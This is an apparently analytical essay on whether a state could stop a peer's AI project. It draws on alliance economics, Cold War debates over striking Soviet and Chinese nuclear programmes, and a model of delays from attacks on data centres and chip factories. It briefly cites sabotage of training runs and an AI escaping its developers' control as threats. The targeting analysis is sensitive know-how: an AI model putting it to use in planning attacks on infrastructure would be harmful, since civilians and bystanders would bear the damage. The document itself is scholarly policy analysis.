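# The limits of a single state's power to stop a peer's AI project

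## The argument that a dominant state can restrain weaker rivals but not equals

A dominant state can sometimes stop a weaker country's dangerous weapons programme on its own, by bombing, sabotage or economic pressure. It has reason to do so when its own benefit outweighs the whole burden of the effort, even if other countries benefit without contributing. A newer question is whether any state could do the same to the artificial intelligence (AI) project of a near-equal. This mainly concerns the United States and China, whose leaders might each want to stop the other's project.

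Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's attempt to build it could threaten a state's survival. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other countries. They expect threatened states to sabotage such a project, and they think the prospect of sabotage will discourage states from attempting one.

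The opposing argument is that no state acting alone can make an equal slow, limit or stop an AI project. If so, the strongest AI powers must rely on coalitions, or on limits that each accepts because the other does. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

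### What stopping an AI project would mean

An AI project is a state's or company's effort to build the most capable AI. Its most visible parts are data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that need a lot of electricity and constant cooling. The chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. A project also needs researchers and engineers, and it produces trained models. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them to another site like any other large file.

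An attacker could target any of these parts. Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders who tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, and hackers who covertly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. More openly, a cyberattack could disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and missiles could destroy the building. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the top of its list, a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent.

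An attacker might seek a delay, a lasting halt, or a change of policy. Delay is the most modest aim, and Delaney counts an attack as successful if it sets a project back by at least six months. A lasting halt is much harder, because missiles that destroy a data centre do not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or what the staff know. The attacker would have to keep watching and strike again each time the target rebuilt. A change of policy requires the target's leaders to decide to give up the project, which destruction alone cannot bring about. Delaney therefore treats American acquiescence as a separate step after China's attack, with its own reasons for and against.

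Delay also helps only if someone uses the time. In a year, the attacker might catch up, researchers might make AI safer, or governments might negotiate. If none of this happens, the same danger returns a year later, with a more hostile target.

### The theory of the willing hegemon

The idea that one strong state may supply a benefit for everyone comes from economics. A collective good is something that benefits every member of a group once it exists, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each member would rather let the others pay, so large groups tend to go without. The American economist Mancur Olson worked out the exception in the 1960s. Let V<sub>g</sub> be the value of the good to the whole group, V<sub>i</sub> its value to one member, and C its total cost. That member's share of the benefit is F<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> / V<sub>g</sub>, and the member gains by paying for everything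 alone whenever

F<sub>i</sub> > C / V<sub>g</sub>, which is the same as V<sub>i</sub> > C.

Suppose a good is worth 1,000 to a group and costs 150. A member who receives a fifth of the benefit gets 200 and will buy the good alone. In a group of ten equal members, each gets 100, so nobody will buy it alone. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has an incentive to provide the good even if that member must bear the full cost. Such a group needs no agreement or organisation to obtain the good, and it is most likely to exist where members are very unequal in size.

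Even a privileged group gets too little of the good, because the large member stops once the burden of providing more outweighs the added benefit to itself, whatever the benefit to others. So a dominant state that was willing to suppress dangerous projects would still do less than the rest of the world might want.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this to NATO. In their simplest example, Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does, and both face the same price for it. Once Big Atlantis has bought the amount it wants, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it spends nothing. The figures for 1964 fitted fairly well. Across 14 NATO members, those with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of national income on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg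 1.7%, though Portugal, a poor country, spent 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser qualify their model by noting that forces can also serve a purely national purpose, as Portugal's did in its war in Angola, and that national benefits make a state willing to pay for more. Stopping a rival's AI project would likewise bring both shared and national benefits, because everyone would be safer from an AI that escaped control and the state that stopped the project would keep its lead.

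The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave the leading state a still larger role. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, set out his argument that the Great Depression went so deep because no country stabilised the world economy. A stabilising country had to keep its market open to goods that others could not sell, lend abroad in bad times, and supply cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914. Kindleberger wrote in 1973, "In 1929, the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Political scientists developed his argument into hegemonic stability theory, in which a hegemon is a state clearly more powerful than the others. Hegemonic provision is the general term for one dominant state supplying a benefit to all because its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost.

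These theories don't transfer easily to stopping a rival's AI project, because they all treat the cost of providing the good as given. Olson and Zeckhauser assumed a constant price, the same for every ally. They conceded that real costs vary, but argued that allies differ so much in how they value defence that the variation would rarely matter. In their model, the enemy cannot raise the cost. A state trying to suppress an AI project faces a target that largely determines how difficult and expensive the task is, because the target can bury its data centres, spread them out, guard them, rebuild them and retaliate.

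Webb and Krasner (1989) pointed out in *Hegemonic stability theory* that scholars of hegemony had argued almost entirely about relations among capitalist countries and had largely ignored the Soviet bloc. By their figures, American output was more than three times Soviet output in 1951 and still almost twice as large in 1984. The United States of the 1950s was a hegemon by any of the theory's measures, but it provided open markets and a currency to countries that mostly wanted them. That record is poor evidence that a hegemon can force restraint on a determined opponent, even one with a third of its output.

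### When attacking alone would pay

In this argument, a peer is a state close enough to the attacker in military, economic and AI strength to do it comparable harm in return. It need not be equal in AI. The November 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put total American compute at ten times China's and estimated that this gap equals one to two years of progress. China can still be a peer on those figures, because it could retaliate with missiles, cyberattacks or economic measures regardless of how good its AI models are.

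A rough test brings the target's power to resist and retaliate into Olson's condition. A state that considers only its own interest will act alone if

B × D > C + q × L.

B is the state's own benefit from each year of delay, and D is the number of years the attack delays the project. C is the direct cost of the operation, q is the chance that it sets off a major escalation, and L is the attacker's loss if it does. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only show how these quantities interact.

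| | Weak target | Peer | Peer, when the attacker fears for its survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, benefit per year of delay | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| D, years of delay | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C, direct cost | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| q, chance of major escalation | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| L, loss if it happens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Benefit, B × D** | **300** | **150** | **7,500** |
| **Expected cost, C + q × L** | **30** | **1,050** | **1,050** |

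The dominant state attacks the weak target because the benefit is ten times the expected loss. Attacking the peer would bring an expected loss seven times the benefit, and would break even only if the chance of escalation fell to 1%, since (150 − 50) / 10,000 = 0.01.

Most of the difference comes from escalation. If the peer were merely tougher, delay would fall to 1.5 years and direct cost would rise to 50, while q and L would stay as they were for the weak target. The benefit would then be 150 and the cost 60, so the dominant state would still attack. If the weak target instead had the peer's q and L and nothing else changed, the cost would jump from 30 to 1,020, against a benefit of 300. Other invented numbers could reverse the result, but hardening a project might halve the delay or double the direct cost, whereas a target's ability to hit back hard multiplies both the chance of a disaster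 and its size.

Covert sabotage looks attractive for the same reason, because it might keep q very low. But an operation that delayed this peer's project by half a year at a direct cost of 20 would be worthwhile only if the chance of major escalation stayed below 0.3%. A lasting halt is a worse option because every attack repeats the risk. If the risks are independent, five attacks at 10% each carry a 41% chance of at least one major escalation, for seven and a half years of delay.

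The last column of the table makes the argument less reassuring. If leaders believe that a rival's AI would end their state's independence, a year of delay may be worth 5,000 to them instead of 100. The attack then passes the test easily, and would still pass at any chance of escalation below about 75%. With the peer's other numbers unchanged, any B above 700 is enough for the attack to pass.

Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders could come to see things this way, and compare sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors' advantage over the Aztecs. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will mount attacks that delay the American project by six months or more. These are one researcher's judgements,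 with no model or data behind them, but Delaney takes the danger of escalation seriously and still considers an attack more likely than not if China has this fear.

The loss L would probably rise along with B, though. A target that sees its AI project as vital to its future has more reason to retaliate hard, and Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. If L were 100,000, the expected cost would be 10,050, and even the frightened state would hold back.

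The test describes what a self-interested state would do, not whether it would be right to do it, so it ignores the harm that a war would do to everyone else. It also treats q as a risk that attacking creates, so leaders who expect war anyway should count only the added risk. Finally, it treats each state as a single decision-maker. Delaney makes the same simplification and admits that it fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the important decisions about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash use a broader framework of variables and also consider whether a state might go to war to secure AI's advantages for itself, a motive the test omits.

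### The argument in numbered premises

With the test in hand, the case against acting alone can be set out like this:

1. A peer's compute is hard to destroy for long.
2. A peer's own AI helps it to resist attack and to recover.
3. A peer's nuclear forces make escalation intolerable.
4. Economic pressure does not make up for what force cannot achieve.
5. Therefore no state can impose restraint on a peer alone at acceptable cost.

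Premises 1 and 2 lower D and raise C. Premise 3 makes q × L very large, and premise 4 removes the lower-cost alternative to an attack. The conclusion depends on the word "acceptable", and what leaders will accept depends on B. Even if all four premises are true, a desperate state might still attack, and either fail or succeed with terrible losses. The conclusion also covers only states acting alone. Ten states that each valued a year's delay at 100 would together gain 1,500 from the attack on the peer in the table, more than its expected cost of 1,050, although none of them would accept that cost by itself.

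People who work on the subject dispute every premise. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the first outright. They argue that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in. Delaney agrees that compute is very concentrated at present, but thinks the United States might carry on in hardened underground sites or by spreading training across many places. They are partly addressing different questions. The premise is about how long an owner needs to replace a data centre, which cannot be inferred from how easy the data centre is to hit.

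Evidence on the second premise is thinner, partly because a peer may hide what it has. *China's Mythos Moment*, published by ChinaTalk in 2026, describes how a Chinese counterpart to Mythos, a powerful American model with restricted access, might appear. In one scenario, Chinese laboratories and ministries keep the model to themselves, and outsiders hear only rumours. A state attacking China would then not know what capabilities it faced. But AI also helps attackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

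The nuclear premise looks the most solid today, and most doubts about it concern the future. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile shield work. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could completely disarm a nuclear power, and expects that dozens of warheads might survive. A state that did manage it would no longer be facing a peer, so this possibility changes which states the argument covers more than it refutes the argument. A more immediate objection is that nuclear weapons may do little to prevent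 sabotage too small or too deniable to provoke a war.

The main instrument of economic pressure is export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, the American company that makes Mythos, argued in 2026 that a shortage of compute is what limits Chinese laboratories. It said they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, tighter controls might widen the gap considerably. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and stands to gain from tighter controls, which is a reason for some caution. Even if its account is correct, a rival that is one, two or even three years behind is still running an AI project. Export controls could therefore preserve an American lead without refuting the fourth premise, if the aim is to make China stop.

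## When Washington and Moscow considered destroying a rival's nuclear programme

The closest precedents for attacking a rival's AI project come from the early nuclear age. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1954 and China in 1963–64, and in 1969 Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites. None of these attacks took place. For much of that time the target had no nuclear weapons or only a handful, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain the restraint.

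### The Soviet Union, 1945–1954

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It came about as close as any state has to being Olson's willing hegemon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the first bombs, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that tried.

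The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that such ideas were surprisingly common in Washington until late 1954. Officials knew that their lead was a "wasting asset", worth less with each bomb the Soviet Union built. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech in favour of starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. The United States then had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts these calls among the rare proposals to attack a country that already had nuclear weapons.

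Military studies gave little support to the idea. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon expected planned atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender. The committee thought Soviet armies would still be able to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in April 1950, considered war as one of four possible courses and rejected it partly for this reason. It added that a surprise attack would repel many Americans and that even victory would not settle the underlying political conflict.

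Another problem with Anderson's idea of hitting only the bomb sites was that the Americans knew very little about them. Just before the 1949 test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Its analysts were wrong by four years, so they could hardly promise that bombers would find every site that mattered.

President Eisenhower reopened the question in September 1953, when he wondered in a private note to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. His government formally rejected preventive war about a year later. By then the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device and was building bombers that could reach American cities. The threat of nuclear retaliation helps to explain why the debate ended, but not why Truman's government did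 not attack while the United States had a nuclear monopoly.

### China, 1963–1964

American planning against China went further, and its records are much fuller. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed it from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security assistant, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, later remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese sites. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) discusses Foster's own remark about an "accidental drop" on them.

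Bundy claimed in the 1980s that all this had been talk, with no serious planning. Historians still disagree about how much Kennedy wanted a strike, but there was certainly planning. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, bombing and a tactical nuclear strike on one Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, who forwarded the list, advised against open force because China might sign a ban under pressure and then ignore it, and because an American attack carried a serious risk of retaliation and escalation. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between a wider war and China quickly giving in.

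Kennedy's officials therefore tried to recruit Moscow. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963. Dobrynin complained instead about American plans for a nuclear force shared with NATO allies, including West Germany. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that force as part of a bargain, but his secretary of state objected. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. A leak about plotting with Washington against another communist state would also have damaged his standing in the world communist movement.

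The Americans went on planning without him. At the end of July a Pentagon official asked for a plan to delay the Chinese programme by conventional bombing. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, offered commandos for a raid. Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far inland as Baotou, one of the main sites, without being shot down. The president said he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs finished the bombing plan in December. It needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

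In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, became the first civilian official to analyse an attack on China's nuclear programme in detail. He compared four methods. An American air attack would take too many flights. Taiwan could not mount an air attack by itself, and the United States could not plausibly hide its help. An attack by agents inside China was impractical because the United States had none available. A 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan could badly damage a site but would not destroy it completely. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years. China would probably start again in underground plants with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.

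A delay of four or five years is longer than the three years assumed for the weak target in the previous section's table, but Johnson opposed an attack mainly because he thought the delay was worth little. In a study finished in 1963, he had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of military power in Asia, since American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In the terms of the earlier test, B was too small to justify the risk, even with a fairly large D. George Rathjens, an arms control official, replied only in December 1964, after China had tested a bomb. He argued that Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than the same loss would hurt China.

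On 15 September 1964, Bundy, the secretaries of state and defence and the director of the CIA agreed that it would be better to let China test than to make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the options of attacking if war broke out for some other reason and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson, who was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, approved this the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised joint action with Dobrynin again. Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either of their countries. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

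Fallout from the explosion showed that the Americans had badly misread the programme. Their analysts had assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they had mistaken a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson, relying on the same intelligence, had called incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete. Lanzhou had been producing suitable uranium since January, and even a successful raid on Baotou in the spring of 1964 would have left it untouched. As late as 26 August, the Americans officially estimated that China would not test before the end of the year.

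Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good. China's cautious behaviour as a nuclear power supports their conclusion, but nobody in 1964 could be sure that China would be cautious. Kennedy never saw Robert Johnson's work, and Burr and Richelson don't claim to know what he would have decided had he lived.

### China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union sounded out the United States about the same programme. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and more clashes followed. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how Moscow combined offers of border talks with nuclear threats. Soviet radio broadcast warnings in Mandarin about the range and power of Soviet missiles. In June, bomber units moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese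 nuclear sites. That summer Soviet officials asked several foreign communist parties how they would react to a nuclear attack on China.

On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) includes the American record of the conversation and identifies Davydov as a KGB intelligence officer. It leaves open whether he was helping to frighten China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both.

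American officials could not agree on what it meant either. The State Department put the chance of an attack well below 50%. Its analysts reasoned that Moscow could not be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China would rebuild, and that the attack might start a long and possibly all-out war. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, an intelligence assessment from August 1969, found "some chance" that Moscow would think it could strike without being drawn into a large war. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly. These are all American guesses about Soviet thinking, so they are weaker evidence than the papers of 1963–64, in which officials explained their own choices.

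Washington chose to stay neutral rather than encourage an attack. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, argued in a memorandum that a limited war between the two communist powers would be no disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of Chinese nuclear weapons. Kissinger thought highly of the memorandum, but he was more interested in better relations with China. Both times, the state whose help or consent mattered wanted to use its relationship with the target for other purposes.

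In April China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had dismissed the Soviet threats as an empty show. Beijing changed its mind after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a strike, and within weeks it accepted talks on the border. Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear coercion. Advocates of nuclear superiority also like to cite it, and the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues against their general theory that a larger arsenal can extract political concessions. Even on Gerson's reading, the threats brought China to border talks but did not end its nuclear programme.

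The threats also made accidental war more likely. China's leaders convinced themselves that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They left Beijing in October and put their small nuclear force on full alert, the only time China has done so.

### Why none of the attacks happened

Fear of a wider war was a major concern in all three cases, and it did not depend on the target having many nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe with conventional forces. China could have attacked Taiwan or American bases in 1964. In 1969, according to Gerson, China relied on its manpower and readiness for a long war because it had little confidence in its nuclear force. A state can therefore make L, the attacker's loss from escalation, very large before it becomes a serious nuclear power. A modern nuclear-armed peer can threaten nuclear retaliation in addition to these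 conventional responses.

The lack of a partner mattered most in 1964, when President Johnson's advisers ruled out acting alone but kept open the option of acting with Moscow. That fits the view that coalitions can do what single states cannot, but no one knows whether Johnson would have gone ahead if Khrushchev had agreed.

Poor intelligence would probably have undermined an attack, but it did less to prevent one. Robert Johnson warned that the United States might not have found every target, but neither he nor most of his colleagues suspected that they were wrong about the bomb's fuel. Because leaders cannot allow for gaps they do not know about, a more confident president might have ordered the raid on Baotou.

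Legal and moral objections are harder to weigh. NSC-68 took the moral objection seriously, and the advisers of 1964 referred to "unprovoked" action. Robert Johnson wrote mostly about foreign reactions, including charges of racism and of starting a war, which he treated more as political problems than as moral ones. American records from 1969 show little sign that Soviet officials had legal or moral qualms. A Soviet general in Tehran told an American that Moscow would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces.

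One more reason in 1964, possibly the decisive one, was that senior officials had come to think the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. This limits what the case can prove about AI, because the United States decided that stopping China wasn't worth the trouble, rather than trying and failing. Leaders who believed that a rival's AI would end their independence, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, could not reason in the same way.

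### How often states attack, and how much delay they gain

Three decisions are a small sample, but statistical work covers more cases. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analyses every occasion between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or consider it when they had already been in violent conflict with the target, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of earlier conflict was almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A team that reran the study's data and code in 2020 got the same figure.

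Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking or considering an attack. No target in the data had nuclear weapons, so this finding covers only the retaliation that a non-nuclear country can threaten, and it doesn't refute the argument that a peer's ability to hit back protects it. The data also count serious consideration together with actual attacks, so Kennedy's planning against China counts as a failure of deterrence even though the United States never attacked. Individual decisions suggest that both concerns do matter when a state finally decides whether to strike. Fuhrmann's own chapter reports that fear of the military consequences helped to stop American strikes on China and later on North Korea, and that fear of condemnation was one reason India left a Pakistani enrichment plant alone in the 1980s.

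A theoretical result supports the distinction between weak targets and peers more directly. *Replication Data for: Unfair Fights* summarises a model of bargaining between a declining state and a rising one, in which the costs of war depend on how unequal the two are at the start. In the model, preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap is large. Rising states close to parity are not particularly dangerous, although scholars have long thought them especially prone to war. The result depends on the model's assumptions, so it shows that the argument is coherent but not that real leaders behave that way.

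Fuhrmann and Kreps later studied 16 attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2007 to see whether such attacks work. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set production back by a few months. In 1991 American bombers damaged several Iraqi nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and some facilities escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

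The best-known successful attacks had unusually easy targets. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on a single reactor, which Israel destroyed. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, they faced several protected sites. Scholars still dispute how much even the raid on Iraq achieved. Fuhrmann and Kreps also noted that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. At that stage, an attacker has the weakest legal case and arguably the least reason to be sure that the danger is real.

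Attacks on weak targets therefore succeed less reliably than the argument for hegemonic provision implies. The three years of delay assumed for the weak target in the earlier table now seems optimistic. But with the other invented numbers unchanged, the attack is still worthwhile if it causes more than 0.3 years of delay, or about four months. A dominant state can accept a mediocre result when the target can do little in return, so it may attack weak rivals fairly often and still fail to stop some of them permanently.

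### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

An early nuclear programme needed one scarce physical material, and the plants that made it were hard to replace. Destroying the Lanzhou enrichment plant in 1963 would have denied China the uranium for its first bomb. The nearest equivalent in an AI project is its stock of chips. An attacker can destroy those too, but trained models, unlike uranium, can be copied and sent over a network, so copies may survive elsewhere.

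The Chinese programme belonged to the state and had no customers, whereas many AI data centres belong to companies that also serve hospitals, banks and foreign clients. An attack on them would hurt many people with no part in the dispute, possibly including the attacker's own citizens and allies. Civilian status has not protected nuclear facilities in the past. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times during the Iran-Iraq War, and Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was officially civilian and under international inspection. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection in war, but data centres have only the general ban on attacking civilian objects, which lapses when an object makes an effective contribution to military action.

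Large AI data centres would be easier to find than the nuclear plants China hid behind code names and did not announce. AI companies advertise their largest data centres to investors, and satellites can see the buildings and their power lines. But the outside of a building reveals little about the model inside. American analysts misidentified the fuel for China's bomb in 1964 even though they had photographs of the right plants, and someone watching a data centre could similarly mistake a major training run for ordinary commercial work. AI also has no clear equivalent of a first nuclear test, which gave the Americans a recognisable deadline. An attacker worried about superintelligence would have to decide when to act without an agreed sign that time was running out.

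In all three cases, the stronger state was also considering an attack on the weaker one. In Delaney's AI scenario, the weaker state, China, attacks the leader, the United States. A few weaker states have planned or tried similar attacks on a rival's nuclear programme. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967, and Libya looked for partners to attack it after 1981, but neither went ahead. Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991 and missed by a wide margin. These countries were much weaker than China is today, so their cases are weak evidence of what a capable second-placed power would do.

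Timing may be the most important difference. Each nuclear debate took place while the target was still vulnerable but would soon be less so, which gave advocates of an attack their best argument. The United States and China have both had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years, so neither has ever been able to attack the other's AI project without facing a nuclear power.

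## How much delay attacks on data centres and chip factories would buy

If a state attacked a nuclear-armed peer's AI project, the length of the delay would depend more on how fast the target could replace its lost chips, and how much research it could do with the rest, than on how many chips the attack destroyed.

### Why destroying chips does not stop a project

Compute is vulnerable both at the data centres that hold the chips already in use and at the factories that make new ones. There are far fewer factories than data centres. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a small number of plants make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory those chips need and the lithography machines that print their circuits.

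Data centres outnumber chip factories, and companies are building more of them very quickly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put this year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's economic output. Worldwide spending is close to $1 trillion. At this pace, many of the chips a project will use in two years have not been made yet, so an attack on today's data centres cannot destroy them.

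Suppose a country's stock of compute triples every year, and call the stock on the day of the attack 1. Without an attack, the stock after t years is 3<sup>t</sup>. If an attack destroys 90% of existing chips and construction continues as planned, the stock is 3<sup>t</sup> − 0.9. The loss is 90% of the stock at first, but only 10% of what the country would have had after two years. If the attacker instead hits factories and cuts deliveries of new chips by 90%, the stock is 0.9 + 0.1 × 3<sup>t</sup>. The growth rate is invented, and the calculation ignores improvements in algorithms.

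| | Delay in reaching today's compute | Delay in reaching 3 times today's | Delay in reaching 9 times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips destroyed, construction as planned | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 90% of existing chips destroyed, construction at half pace | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 90% of new chips prevented, existing chips untouched | none | 21 months | 24 months |
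| 90% of existing chips destroyed and 90% of new chips prevented | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |

If superintelligence needs nine times today's compute, destroying nearly every chip in the country delays it by a month. Destroying the factories causes a far longer delay, but only while the project still needs many more chips than it has. Once it has enough chips installed, losing the factories causes no delay.

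Better algorithms shorten these delays further. Researchers use the term effective compute for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. If a project loses half its chips in an attack and then finds a method that trains an equally good model with half the computation, its effective compute returns to its earlier level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that some advances do not depend on big clusters of chips in particular places, so it is hard to see how attacking clusters would prevent them.

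### What a model of strikes found

A quantitative model from 2026 applies the same reasoning to actual forecasts. It starts from an assumed amount of effective compute that might be enough for a given capability, such as superintelligence, and calculates how much later a country would reach that amount after an attack. The model takes the growth of the world's compute from a published forecast. For each country's share and how it is divided among sites, it uses data from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A separate forecasting model links compute to software progress, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

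Because the Epoch data on China were sparse, the author started from an outside estimate that China has about 14% of the world's AI compute. The author lowered this to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States will have partly closed off China's access to foreign chips through legal imports, smuggling and remote use.

The smallest attacks in the model hit either the largest data centres or the factories. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute barely changed the timetable, for the same reason as in the table's first row. Attacks on factories caused delays up to nearly ten times as long. The author counts ten or fewer advanced chip and packaging plants, and losing them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory and lithography machines were unharmed.

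Attacks on chip factories would set a rival's project back most while AI is still immature, but at that stage leaders have little evidence that the danger is real. By the time powerful models have provided that evidence, most of the necessary chips may already be in place. Fuhrmann and Kreps found a similar pattern in nuclear history, where the successful attacks came well before the target was close to building a bomb.

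A medium attack hits data centres and factories together. In the model, adding factories does not raise the maximum delay by much, but the attack remains useful for longer, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. In a maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90% of the target's compute and then 90% of whatever new compute comes online each month. This works much better than a single attack, but it means a continuing war against the target's mainland and makes peace harder to negotiate afterwards.

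The author's rough estimate is that attacks on data centres and chip factories would cause a delay of one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario gave a delay of more than three years, because software would by then be improving so fast that even a small stock of chips would allow a lot of progress. To cause a delay of several years, the attacker would have to destroy several dozen targets.

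These figures can replace the 1.5-year delay assumed in the first section's test of an attack on a peer. With a five-year delay, the benefit is 500 and the expected cost is still 1,050, so a state that values each year at 100 would still hold back. A state that fears for its survival and values each year at 5,000 would attack for a delay of only about two and a half months. The length of the delay matters to leaders between these extremes, such as those who value each year at 400 and would attack for a five-year delay but not for a one-year delay.

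*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides an independent check on the lower part of the range. It estimates that a tenfold gap in compute is worth one to two years, which implies a similar delay for a country that loses 90% of both its existing and its new chips. But this is a rule of thumb from peacetime, when laboratories are not being bombed.

### Pooling the surviving chips

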